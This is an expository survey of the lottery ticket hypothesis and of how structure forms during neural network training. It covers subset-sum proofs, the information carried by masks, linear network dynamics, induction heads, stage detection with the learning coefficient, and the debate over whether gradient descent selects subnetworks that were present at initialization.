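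Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that, without any training, matches the accuracy of a trained network with the same number of weights. This conjecture is called the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. They reasoned that if each subnetwork has a tiny chance q of being close to a good trained network, the chance that none of S subnetworks is close is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. This argument gives a reason to expect the result but doesn't prove it, because subnetworks share weights and so their chances are not independent.

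Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof. Their theorem concerns a target, meaning any fixed network f that someone wants to imitate. It makes these assumptions:

- The target is a ReLU network of depth l with bounded weights, so that no layer can make its input vector longer.
- The inputs are bounded too, with length at most 1.
- The random network g is twice as deep as the target, and its weights θ₀ are uniform between −1 and 1.
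- The width of g is at least some polynomial in the target's width and depth, the number of inputs, 1/ε and log(1/δ), where ε is the largest error allowed and δ is the chance of failure.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a mask m such that

|g(x; m ⊙ θ₀) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every allowed input x

The proof builds this mask one target weight at a time. Because of the cut-off at zero, each weight needs one connection for positive inputs and another for negative ones. The mask keeps random connections that happen to have nearly the right values and removes the others. Two random layers approximate each layer of the target, so g has to be twice as deep.

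Finding a close match for every weight requires a very wide random network. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) gives the required width as about d⁵l²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, for a target network of width d and depth l and an error of ε. Halving the error would require a random network about four times as wide.

### Adding up random numbers

Pensia and colleagues reduced this width by combining several random weights to imitate one target weight. Suppose the target turns x into 0.70x. The random network sends x through four connections with weights 0.41, −0.63, 0.29 and 0.88, then adds up the results. As it stands, it returns 0.95x. Keeping only the first and third connections gives

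0.41 + 0.29 = 0.70

Four numbers have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, counting the empty one. Every target between 0 and 0.95 lies within 0.09 of one of the 16 subset sums. If the mask could keep at most one connection, the error could be as large as 0.235.

Each additional candidate doubles the number of subsets, while the range their sums cover grows much more slowly, so the typical gap between neighbouring sums shrinks by about half. About seven candidates give enough sums for a precision of one part in a hundred (2⁷ = 128), and about twenty for one part in a million (2²⁰ is just over a million). Picking the single closest number would take on the order of a hundred and a million candidates respectively. For a precision of ε, the number of candidates therefore grows with log(1/ε) in the subset method, compared with 1/ε when picking a single number.

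The sums are not evenly spaced, so these figures are too low for a guarantee. In 1998 the mathematician George Lueker proved that a constant multiple of the logarithm is enough, with high probability. Pensia and colleagues adapted his theorem to ReLU networks and showed that a random network of depth 2l is wide enough if its width is at least

C · d · log(dl / min(ε, δ))

for some constant C. The other assumptions resemble those of Malach and colleagues, but the conclusion is stronger. With probability at least 1 − δ, the same random network contains an approximation of every target of that size at once, and only the mask differs from one target to another.

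They tried the method on a two-layer network that they had trained on MNIST to 97.19% accuracy. For each of its 397,000 weights, they drew about 21 random candidates and used an optimization program to choose a subset. The resulting approximation had the same accuracy, used about 3.7 million random coefficients, and took 21.5 hours to compute on 36 processor cores.

### Extensions to transformers

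Later work extended the theorems to more kinds of network. A Transformer compares words through attention, which multiplies the input by two weight matrices, the query and the key. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) noticed in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* that the comparison depends only on the product of these matrices. The subset-sum argument needs two random matrices in a row, so random attention needs no extra layers. For input dimension d and H parallel attention heads, the query and key need an inner dimension of about d · log(Hd^(3/2)/ε).

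In an experiment on made-up data, the error shrank exponentially as this dimension grew, halving for about every 12 dimensions added. Otsuka and colleagues also proved a version for whole transformers, but only for those without normalization layers, which rescale the signals between layers and are normally present in language models. In tests with GPT-2 models, they used edge-popup to search for masks. Following their theory, they made the random query and key weights about 2.8 times larger than usual, which gave better subnetworks.

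*A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) covers weights rounded to a limited set of values. Subnetworks that work without training are now known to exist in many kinds of network.

### What the mask contributes

It is harder to justify the conclusion that the structure was already there because a good subnetwork exists. The result of Pensia and colleagues applies to every target network of a given size, so a random network that contains a good digit classifier also contains one that labels every 3 as an 8. Similarly, a person can produce any sentence by crossing out letters on a long enough page of random ones, but that person's choices determine the sentence.

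The search over masks can put the solution into the network, because choosing which weights to keep can encode a lot of information. There are about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ ways to keep 500 weights out of 1,000, so specifying one takes about 995 bits, nearly one bit per weight. For the Wide ResNet-50, a mask that keeps 30% of the 69 million weights can encode about 61 million bits. Recording the correct label of every ImageNet training image would take about 13 million bits.

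These figures are upper limits on how much information a mask holds about the task, because a mask chosen by coin flips takes just as many bits to write down and holds none. The actual amount depends on how rare good masks are. If one mask in a thousand worked, finding one would supply only about 10 bits, and the network's performance would be due mostly to its starting weights.

Good masks seem to be rare. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) removed 90% of the weights from a small network and tested the remaining untrained weights on Fashion-MNIST. Random masks gave 8.9% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. SNIP and GraSP, which choose a mask before any training, gave 9.5% and 11.3%. The only masks that worked came from the two methods that learned extensively from the data, iterative magnitude pruning (64.2%) and edge-popup (77.7%).

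Christopherson and colleagues consider it settled that these subnetworks exist and treat finding them as the remaining problem. Edge-popup requires the user to choose in advance how much of each layer to keep. Their method instead gives each layer a second set of scores that compete with the real ones for places in the mask, and the result determines the fraction kept. It reached 78.0% accuracy with 10% of the weights left, about the same as edge-popup, so the gain at this size is mainly that the user doesn't have to choose the fractions. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no method can be both fast and certain to find the best mask for every dataset.

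The theory also suggests that the solution comes from the mask. Pensia and colleagues proved that a random network needs at least on the order of d² · log(1/ε) weights for masks to approximate every linear function from d inputs to d outputs to precision ε. Such a function has d² weights, and storing each one to precision ε takes about log₂(1/ε) bits. The mask therefore needs about as many bits as a list of the target's weights. In the proofs and the MNIST experiment, the mask is in effect such a list, because it is built from the target's known weights.

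*Slot Machines* (2021) shows more plainly how selecting a subnetwork resembles training. It gives each connection a set of fixed random values and learns which one to use. On MNIST, LeNet reached 97.0% accuracy with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight. With 65,536 well-spread values, choosing one would be much like setting an ordinary 16-bit weight. Every possible trained network would then have been present at the start, so the claim that the trained network was already there would no longer explain anything.

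### The reply that the weights never changed

A reasonable reply is that the search never adjusted the surviving weights. They had their values before the network saw any data, and together they compute the right answers. Ramanujan and colleagues also point out that each mask suits one particular set of random weights. The starting weights therefore contribute something that a mask alone does not.

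A mask also cannot reverse a weight's sign, which limits what it can do. In the second history of the toy network, all six large weights start out positive. No matter which of them a mask removes, the output cannot fall noticeably when an input rises, but a measure of distance sometimes has to. The theorems avoid this problem by requiring a random network large enough to contain suitable weights of both signs.

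The reply establishes that a network can perform a task without any adjustment of its weights' values, but not that its features were present at initialization. For networks with one hidden layer, Malach and colleagues compared masks that remove single weights with masks that remove whole neurons. A mask over whole neurons can only choose among the features that initialization supplied. They proved that applying such a mask is equivalent to leaving the hidden layer random and training only the output weights. In general, a network of this kind cannot approximate a single ReLU neuron unless the number of its neurons, or the size of its weights, grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

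A mask over single weights does not have this limitation. Removing some of a neuron's incoming weights changes what the neuron responds to, so the mask can create new features from existing weights. The strong results depend on this freedom. The subnetwork keeps the starting network's weight values, but much of its organisation comes from the mask, which is chosen using the data or a finished target network.

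None of this involves gradient descent on the weights. The theorems concern which functions a random network can express once someone has chosen a mask, whereas ordinary training has no mask and changes all the weights. Suppose the network with the four connections is trained to return 0.70x. At the start it returns 0.95x, which is 0.25x too much. All four connections affect the output in the same way, so gradient descent lowers each weight by 0.0625, and the network then returns 0.70x using all four connections. The weights that began as 0.41 and 0.29, which together made a perfect solution before training, now add up to only 0.575.

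## Structure that forms during training

Researchers study what structure forms during ordinary training by saving copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals and taking the same measurements on each one.

### Three versions of gradual formation

Gradual formation must be stated more exactly before it can be tested against checkpoints. Let q(t) be a score for how well a given part of the finished network does its job at training step t, such as how far the network's accuracy drops without that part. Under gradual formation, q(0) is close to zero, so the part does not work at the start, and training reaches the final score through intermediate states, with later states building on earlier ones.

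Structure can form during training in several ways. In steady growth, a single feature strengthens continuously and q(t) rises with it. In a sequence of stages, the network performs its task in one way, then in a better way, and a second training run goes through the same stages in the same order. In a phase change after hidden progress, q(t) stays flat and then rises sharply, while some other quantity inside the network changes throughout the flat stretch. Showing hidden progress requires measuring that other quantity, because a flat score followed by a jump could also mean that training happened to find a part that was ready to use.

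### A network that learns one pattern at a time

The two-weight network a·b·x only had to learn to return its input. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out what happens when a network has many things to learn. Their network has one hidden layer and no cut-off at zero, so it computes y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights.

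Suppose each input stands for one species and the outputs list its properties. A strong pattern in such data might separate birds from fish, since many species and many properties take part in it. A weaker one might separate robins from canaries. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, everything that matters for training is in the table Σ of correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard method, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into a sum of patterns:

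Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term pairs a combination of inputs, v, with a combination of outputs, u. The number s is the pattern's strength in the data.

Patterns normally compete for the hidden neurons. Saxe and colleagues removed the competition by choosing starting weights that give each pattern its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the others. Each pattern then has only two numbers, w₁ for its path into the hidden layer and w₂ for its path out, and these obey

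T · dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂) and T · dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

Here T is a time constant, the inverse of the learning rate. The product a = w₁w₂ is the strength of the pattern in the network, and learning is complete when a equals s. By the product rule, a changes at the rate (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a)/T. If w₁ and w₂ start out equal, they stay equal, so w₁² + w₂² is 2a and

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/T

With s = 1 and T = 1, this is the equation for the two-weight network. Solving it gives the time that a pattern needs to grow from a₀ to a:

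t = (T/2s) · ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

The table applies this formula to two patterns, one three times as strong as the other.

| | Pattern with s = 3 | Pattern with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.001, reach 10% of s | 0.97T | 2.35T |
| Start at 0.001, reach 50% of s | 1.33T | 3.45T |
| Start at 0.001, reach 90% of s | 1.70T | 4.55T |
| Start at 0.0001, reach 50% of s | 1.72T | 4.61T |

When the strong pattern reaches half its final strength, the weak one has reached 1.4% of its own. The network's error therefore falls in two steps, with a pause between about 1.70T and 2.35T. During the pause, the weak pattern more than triples, from 0.029 to 0.1, but these amounts are too small to show in the error.

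The data determine what this network learns, because each pattern grows until it matches its strength in the data. If the hidden layer has too few neurons for all the patterns, the only stable outcome is to keep the strongest. The data also determine the order in which the network learns the patterns. A starting value ten times smaller delays the two patterns by 0.38T and 1.15T without changing which comes first. To reverse the order, the weak pattern would have to start at about 0.065, which is 65 times the starting value of the strong one.

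The starting weights do determine where each pattern sits. A pattern that begins along a certain direction in the hidden layer stays along that direction throughout training.

Two cautions apply to larger networks. The weak pattern comes second here, but it doesn't build on the strong one and would develop on the same schedule without it, so a fixed order of stages doesn't by itself show that one stage depends on another. Training also needs something to amplify, because the equation gives no growth from exactly zero, but any small positive starting value is enough, which is a much weaker requirement than a lucky subnetwork.

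In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that the formula was still a good approximation when they replaced the special starting weights with small random ones. It also roughly fitted a network with a smooth nonlinear activation function, though they expected that agreement to depend on the task.

### Induction heads

The best-known case of a circuit forming in language models is one that helps them predict repeated text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learn to predict the next one. Suppose a story mentions "the Dursleys" once and later reaches "the Durs". A model that can find the earlier "Durs" and the token that followed it will predict "leys", even if the name never appeared in its training data.

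*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token last time, and make that token a more likely prediction. Because the sequence is random, familiar phrases can't explain this behaviour. In small models, the induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, and the induction head uses this information to find the position that follows an earlier copy of the current token.

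The team followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much the models gained from context by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower (nats are the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference grew to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there. At that difference, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

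Induction heads appeared in the same window, which for large models is the first 1–2% of training. The loss curve also had its only visible bump there. The transition made the models worse at some predictions, such as predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after several mentions of "Mrs Dursley". No scheduled change in the learning rate coincided with the window, and some small models went through the same transition when trained on a different dataset.

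Two things that happen together may still have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. Models with a single layer never form induction heads, because the circuit needs two. An attention head finds tokens by comparing its query with a vector for each position, the key. The team let each head blend the key at position j with the key before it:

new kⱼ = σ · kⱼ + (1 − σ) · kⱼ₋₁

The model learns the blend σ, a number between 0 and 1. With this change, one head can look up a token by its predecessor, so the circuit no longer needs a first head. One-layer models with the change made the same jump in their use of context, and deeper models made it earlier than they had without it.

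The transition came earlier when the first head was unnecessary, which suggests that in ordinary models, part of the wait before the transition is the time two heads take to start working together. If a working pair had been present from the start, making the first head unnecessary should have saved little time. How such interdependent heads get started is a separate problem.

Removing induction heads from small, trained attention-only models eliminated almost all of their gain from context. The evidence for large models is weaker because Olsson and colleagues ran no removal experiments on their largest models and had only about 15 checkpoints for each. They also pointed out that the transition might be when a model first learns to pass information between layers, which would make induction heads one of several results.

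Some models have a cruder solution before they have induction heads. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small two-layer transformer that learns to label items from examples in its context. Before the induction circuit forms, the first-layer heads help reduce the loss through a direct route to the output. The loss drops suddenly when the circuit forms, and accuracy ends at 99.99%. Cutting the direct route then lowers accuracy by only 0.01 points, so the trained network no longer relies on it.

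### Stages in the local learning coefficient

Olsson and colleagues knew which circuit they were looking for. A more general method would detect that something inside a network is changing without specifying what. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the local learning coefficient, which measures how many ways a network's weights can vary without making the network perform worse.

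Take weights at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, so does this volume, in proportion to

ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a second geometric quantity that equals 1 in simple cases. For a single weight with loss w², the low-loss region is an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. For two weights with loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. The network a·b·x also has two weights, but its loss is zero for any pair with a·b = 1. Its low-loss region is a thin strip along a curve, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is only 1/2. A low coefficient means that many changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, and in that sense the network is simple.

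Nobody can compute this volume directly for a transformer. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ by taking noisy gradient steps from a checkpoint, with a pull back towards it, and measuring how much the loss rose on average. Strictly, the definition applies only at a minimum, which a half-trained network has not reached, but the estimates were stable when the pull was strong enough.

Researchers trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and divided the training run wherever the estimated coefficient briefly levelled off. They looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure only after they had divided the run.

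| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads developed, and predictions improved with context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

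In the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same part of the model's internal signal. According to Hoogland and colleagues, this happened before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The changes may have overlapped, because some first-layer heads were already attending a little more to the previous token during this stage. Even so, the circuit began to form thousands of steps before the induction heads became visible.

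The coefficient fell while the previous-token heads developed, so the model became simpler in this sense. In a second transformer, which learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its context, the coefficient fell for much longer. This model first learned to ignore the examples and guess zero, then learned to use them, and after 40,000 steps many weights in its final normalization layer shrank to zero. During that last period, it got better on typical inputs and worse on unusually large ones. Training can remove structure as well as add it, and the theory of linear networks, in which complexity rises steadily, does not account for this.

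Training runs with other random seeds went through similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that other transformers develop in the same way, and they did not establish that changes in the coefficient cause changes in structure.

### Circuits in larger models

Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released 154 checkpoints for each size, including the untrained weights. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched these checkpoints for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, across 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections, up to 5% of the total, that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task.

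One of the four tasks was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit for this task includes name-mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the end of the sentence. These heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training in models of very different sizes, at about the same time as the ability to do the task or just before. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, in line with the earlier results.

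Models of different sizes can't have the same starting weights, so the similar timing must come from something else they share, such as the training text and settings. Tigges and colleagues connect the timing to a theory that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. This would parallel the linear network, which learns the strongest pattern first.

Beyond a certain point, size had little effect on how quickly models learned. On the task with John and Mary, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million. Frankle and Carbin expected larger networks to be more likely to contain a good subnetwork. If that likelihood limited how quickly these abilities appear, the largest models should have learned them first. A defender of selection could answer that every model above some modest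 size has a good enough subnetwork, so size would stop mattering.

The heads that do a job also change. In the 160-million-weight model, one head began acting as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as days of the week, stopped doing so towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer started. Performance stayed steady, and when Tigges and colleagues measured how much of it depended on each step of the John-and-Mary algorithm, they found no dramatic shifts after the circuit had formed.

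The algorithm persists even when different attention heads take over carrying it out. Anyone who traces a finished model's heads back to their starting weights may therefore be studying replacements, while the heads that first made the circuit work now have other functions. However, the tasks were simple enough for small models, and all the models came from one family.

### Features across checkpoints

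Many of the things a language model represents are smaller than an attention head. To find them, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a candidate feature, such as "plural noun". Following a feature through training is difficult because a dictionary made for one checkpoint may not fit another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested this on the part of a small Pythia model that turns internal activity into predictions. A dictionary fitted to the last checkpoint failed on early ones. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint fitted better, but they needed many more active entries, and the same entry number did not refer to the same feature across dictionaries.

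One solution is to match entries by their behaviour. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) compares how strongly features at neighbouring checkpoints respond to the same texts, and treats two features as the same if the similarity between their responses is at least 0.5. A feature with no match in the earlier checkpoint counts as born. A cut-off like this can make a feature that formed gradually appear to form suddenly, because an earlier version with a similarity of 0.45 does not count as a match.

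In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on several checkpoints at once, which avoided the need to match features between checkpoints. They used it to study subject-verb agreement in three language models with about a billion weights each. In the Pythia model, accuracy rose from near chance (50%) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The model learned agreement with irregular plurals before it could handle sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb.

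To see when each feature mattered, they estimated how switching it off would affect the task at each checkpoint and compared the results. The shares below add up to about 1 for each feature.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
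| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

Features for particular word pieces tend to matter early in training and more abstract ones later, which fits the idea that structure forms in stages. The last row is an exception, because "man" loses its importance and then regains it. In OLMo, another of the models, accuracy mostly stopped improving after 33 billion tokens, but the internal activity kept changing up to 3 trillion.

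The shares are relative, so a feature with a small effect at every checkpoint can have the same shares as one with a large effect. Bayazit and colleagues based each feature's description on their reading of the texts that activated it most strongly. The earliest Pythia checkpoint they selected came after 128 million tokens of training, so their results show how features develop after that point but don't establish what the random weights contained.

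Some structure appears much later. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) tracks retrieval heads, which fetch specific information from earlier in a long text. In OLMo-2, they appeared abruptly after about 2 trillion tokens, hundreds of times later than induction heads in the models of Olsson and colleagues. The study describes the change only as resembling a phase transition. It used 45 checkpoints from a single run, and the average gap between them was about 86 billion tokens, more than thirty times as long as the whole period in which induction heads formed. A change that looks abrupt at this spacing could have taken a long time.

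### A lottery after the start

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, used the language of lottery tickets to describe an experiment on when a feature's quality is settled. Yang studied the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of a finished Pythia model with frozen weights. Because the language model's own features already existed, the experiment shows how the autoencoder's dictionary forms.

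The theory behind it starts with a set of prototype points, all at the average of the data, and a common sharpness β. As long as β is low, the points stay together. Above a critical value, which is 1 divided by the largest variance of the data in any direction, staying together becomes unstable. A point's distance ε from the average then follows

dε/dt = (β − β_c)ε − αε³ + noise

where β_c is the critical value and α is a positive constant. As in the linear network, growth is proportional to what is already there, so tiny differences between points decide which way each one goes.

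Yang gave each feature a purity score, the share of its 100 most activating tokens that belong to the most common part of speech among them. Yang then compared how features ranked by purity at earlier steps with how they ranked at step 20,000. The rank correlation was 0.03 at step 46 and 0.16 at step 261, when the features began to separate. It rose to 0.41 at step 1,000 and 0.88 at step 10,000. The tenth of features that ranked highest at step 1,000 ended with an average purity of 0.82, and the lowest tenth with 0.47. Random tokens would give about 0.22.

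A feature's eventual success can therefore be partly predicted after 5% of training, but a correlation of 0.41 leaves much of the outcome unexplained. Yang calls the comparison with lottery tickets a weak analogy, because the favoured features become identifiable only after training has begun and still need to train together with the others. The lack of any signal at step 46 doesn't rule out an influence from the starting weights. Purity may be the wrong thing to measure that early, and in Yang's own theory random differences at the start help determine each feature's direction.

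### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

Abrupt changes at different times can average out to a smooth loss curve, as Biderman and colleagues warned. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who co-wrote the induction-heads paper, has predicted that language models learn this way, with most circuits forming in small, sudden transitions. The linear network would behave similarly. Its error falls in two visible steps when it learns two patterns, but would fall smoothly if it learned hundreds of patterns with slightly different strengths.

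A smooth loss curve can't test this prediction, because slow, steady learning would also produce one. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) instead splits the loss by groups of examples and by directions in which the weights move. It splits by direction as well because a single example may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. The separate curves contain abrupt drops that don't show in the average loss, and some of these drops correspond to identifiable concepts, both in an artificial task and in ordinary language.

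This supports the prediction that smooth loss curves hide many sudden changes. It does not establish that most circuits form suddenly, or that sudden changes account for most of the fall in the loss. A search for breakthroughs will find abrupt changes and miss slow ones.

How sudden a change looks also depends on the measure and the time axis. Accuracy jumps when the right answer becomes more probable than the wrong one, even if its probability has been rising slowly for a long time, and a logarithmic time axis squeezes late changes together. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports an early transition that is visible on a linear axis, so the axis scale is unlikely to explain it, though the transition could still depend on the choice of measure.

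### What checkpoints can miss

None of this rules out precursors in the starting weights. The induction score measures only whether a head already performs induction, so even if it is near zero at step 0, the heads that later perform induction may have started out better placed to do so than their neighbours.

The other methods are also weakest early in training. Tigges and colleagues warn that the circuits their search finds at early checkpoints are generally not meaningful, because the search relies on the behaviour it is meant to explain and the model still performs badly. Dictionaries made from a finished model also fail on early checkpoints. These methods would therefore be unlikely to find a precursor even if one were present in the public, untrained Pythia weights.

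## Whether gradient descent selects a subnetwork present at the start

The lottery ticket conjecture is that ordinary training of a whole network selects a well-initialized subnetwork and trains it. The conjecture is about the period near the start of training, when methods that follow a network through training are least reliable. Frankle and Carbin did not test it. They also left open whether a network needs a winning ticket to train well, and whether having one is enough.

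*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an essay that surveys the evidence, warns against confusing the hypothesis that good subnetworks ("winning tickets") exist with the conjecture that training concentrates on them, because several popular explanations need the conjecture. One of these explains double descent, the finding that test error can fall, rise and fall again as networks get larger. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, guessed that a network only just large enough to fit its training examples has to use all its weights, while a larger one can rely on its winning tickets. His explanation fails if the hypothesis is true but the conjecture is false.

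### The argument in four premises

The argument for the conjecture has four premises:

1. The random starting network contains a good subnetwork.
2. When the whole network trains, the gradient favours that subnetwork's weights because of their starting values.
3. Training therefore strengthens those weights relative to the rest.
4. By the end, those weights carry out the network's computation.

Experiments support the first premise for small networks, and for some larger ones trained with a low learning rate early in training. The fourth premise is partly right. A small part of a trained network often carries out most of the computation, but pruning would reveal such a part even if its starting values had played no role.

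The experiments on winning tickets do not test the second premise, because they train the ticket alone. In the whole network, a weight changes according to the gradient ∇L(θ), which depends on every other weight through the network's error. In a ticket trained alone, the same weight changes according to ∇L(m ⊙ θ), and the two gradients can differ completely. In the earlier example with four connections, the two weights that already gave the right answer would have had a gradient of zero if trained alone, but training the whole network changed them so that they no longer gave the right answer.

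There is evidence against the strongest form of the third premise, that starting values alone determine which weights training strengthens. If that were true, two runs from the same start should strengthen the same weights, but Grosse and Backes found that the masks from such runs overlapped about as much as random masks. A weaker form remains possible, in which the starting network contains many candidate subnetworks and the order of the examples helps determine which one training selects.

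How much a network gains from having more subnetworks depends on how their quality is distributed, a point that *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* credits to the researcher Abram Demski. If quality follows a bell curve and S subnetworks are independent draws from it, the best one lies about √(2 ln S) standard deviations above the average. For a network with N weights and S = 2ᴺ subnetworks, this is about 1.2√N, so quadrupling the number of weights doubles the best subnetwork's distance above the average. The real gain is probably smaller, because subnetworks share weights. The essay adds that people use larger networks for harder tasks, which may need larger tickets.

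### Two heads that need each other

The conjecture is attractive partly because it offers an answer to a puzzle about circuits. The induction circuit needs one head to copy information about the previous token and another to use it. Together they improve predictions a great deal, but building one without the other seems to bring no benefit, so it is unclear why gradient descent would start on either.

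Neel Nanda considered three explanations. In one, which resembles the evolution of the eye, one part forms because it is useful on its own, and the other part then builds on it. This is plausible in ordinary text, because knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one.

A task that Nanda gave a small two-layer transformer tests whether this could be the whole explanation. The model had to predict the repeated part of a sequence of random tokens. Because the tokens were random, the previous token by itself carried no information about the next one, so a head that copied the previous token was useless on its own. The model learned the task anyway. Nanda did not check that it had formed the standard induction circuit, but at least two parts must have worked together, because a single attention head cannot find a token by looking at that token's neighbour.

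Another explanation is a random walk. Training noise moves the weights around until they happen to form a pair of heads that works slightly, and gradient descent then improves it. Nanda doubted that this was enough, since only a tiny fraction of possible weight settings produce a working pair.

Nanda favoured an explanation based on lottery tickets. Each layer of a randomly initialised network can be seen as a mixture of many rough components, some combinations of which are slightly useful from the start. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens passes on a little information about the previous one. A rough induction head can make some use of this information, so gradient descent weakly pushes both heads towards their final roles. As one head improves, the push on the other grows stronger, which would also explain why the circuit forms in a rapid phase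 change. Nanda described this explanation as speculative and expected all three to play some part.

The two-weight network a·b·x reaches the solution from almost any pair of random starting values. If a starts at 0.01 and b at −0.005, their product has the wrong sign. During training, the sum a + b grows while the difference a − b shrinks, so b crosses zero after about 0.55 units of time. Both weights then grow towards the solution. Two attention heads can be wrong in far more ways than two single weights, so their starting signal could be much weaker, but it does not have to resemble a finished circuit.

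A reader asked Nanda how the lottery explanation differs from the random walk explanation, since in both the gradients accelerate once weak versions of all the parts are in place. He agreed that the two are hard to tell apart. A pair of heads that was slightly useful at initialization looks much like a pair that became slightly useful by chance in the first 200 steps of training.

Repeating the run with the same starting weights but a different order of examples could in principle distinguish the two explanations. The same heads should usually take the same roles if the lottery explanation is right, while under a random walk the roles should move between heads. The stability experiments on image networks suggest that the answer may vary with the network, since initialization determined the outcome for LeNet but not for the larger networks.

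*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* also cautions against circular reasoning. The lottery explanation assumes that gradient descent reinforces useful parts of the starting network. This assumption would explain induction heads, but that does not prove it is true, particularly when other explanations are available.

### Whether the gradient can find a hidden subnetwork

The researcher John Wentworth objected to the second premise. He accepted that a random network may contain a subnetwork that can recognize dogs, but argued that "the subcircuit only detects dogs once the other stuff is disconnected". Until then, its neurons also receive signals from the other connections and do not respond to dogs in particular. Nothing would therefore lead gradient descent to strengthen them for recognizing dogs.

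The update rule makes this more precise. Let h(x) be a hidden neuron's activity on example x, and let y be 1 for dogs and −1 for everything else. Gradient descent changes the neuron's outgoing weight in proportion to

the average over all examples of (y − f(x)) · h(x)

Early in training the output f(x) is close to zero, so the change depends mainly on whether the neuron is more active for dogs than for other images. The formula uses the neuron's activity with all its connections in place, not its activity after pruning.

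Wentworth also argued that the number of possible circuits grows so quickly with their size that no real network could begin with a neuron for each of them. He found it plausible that random networks contain simple parts such as edge detectors, but not that they contain dog detectors.

One reply was that looking for a single neuron is too strict a test. If no neuron responds to dogs but some weighted sum of neurons does, gradient descent can easily find that sum by adjusting the outgoing weights. Wentworth agreed that the right standard is probably between a single neuron and an arbitrary mask. He proposed looking for the tickets among the small changes that training can make to the starting network, not among its subnetworks. Another reply was that every connection belongs to many possible subnetworks, some helpful and some harmful, and that its gradient reflects the balance between them.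 That is compatible with a mild form of selection but gives no reason to expect training to select one particular hidden subnetwork.

The objection is strong against subnetworks that work only once the rest of the network is pruned, the kind the strong lottery ticket hypothesis describes. It does not rule out selection among neurons whose activity already correlates slightly with the task.

Daniel Filan suggested testing the conjecture by comparing tickets found by different methods. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* argues that if iterative magnitude pruning and a method that never trains the weights, such as edge-popup, arrived at almost the same subnetwork, that would be very strong evidence that training selects a subnetwork that was already present.

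Such a comparison needs to control for chance and for the data. Two random masks that each keep half the weights have about half of their kept weights in common, whereas two that each keep 3.6% have only about 3.6% in common, so the overlap is hard to interpret without subtracting the amount expected by chance. Masks can also agree because of the data, for instance by dropping the connections to the blank edges of MNIST images. Comparing masks from different random initializations would show how much of the agreement comes from the data.

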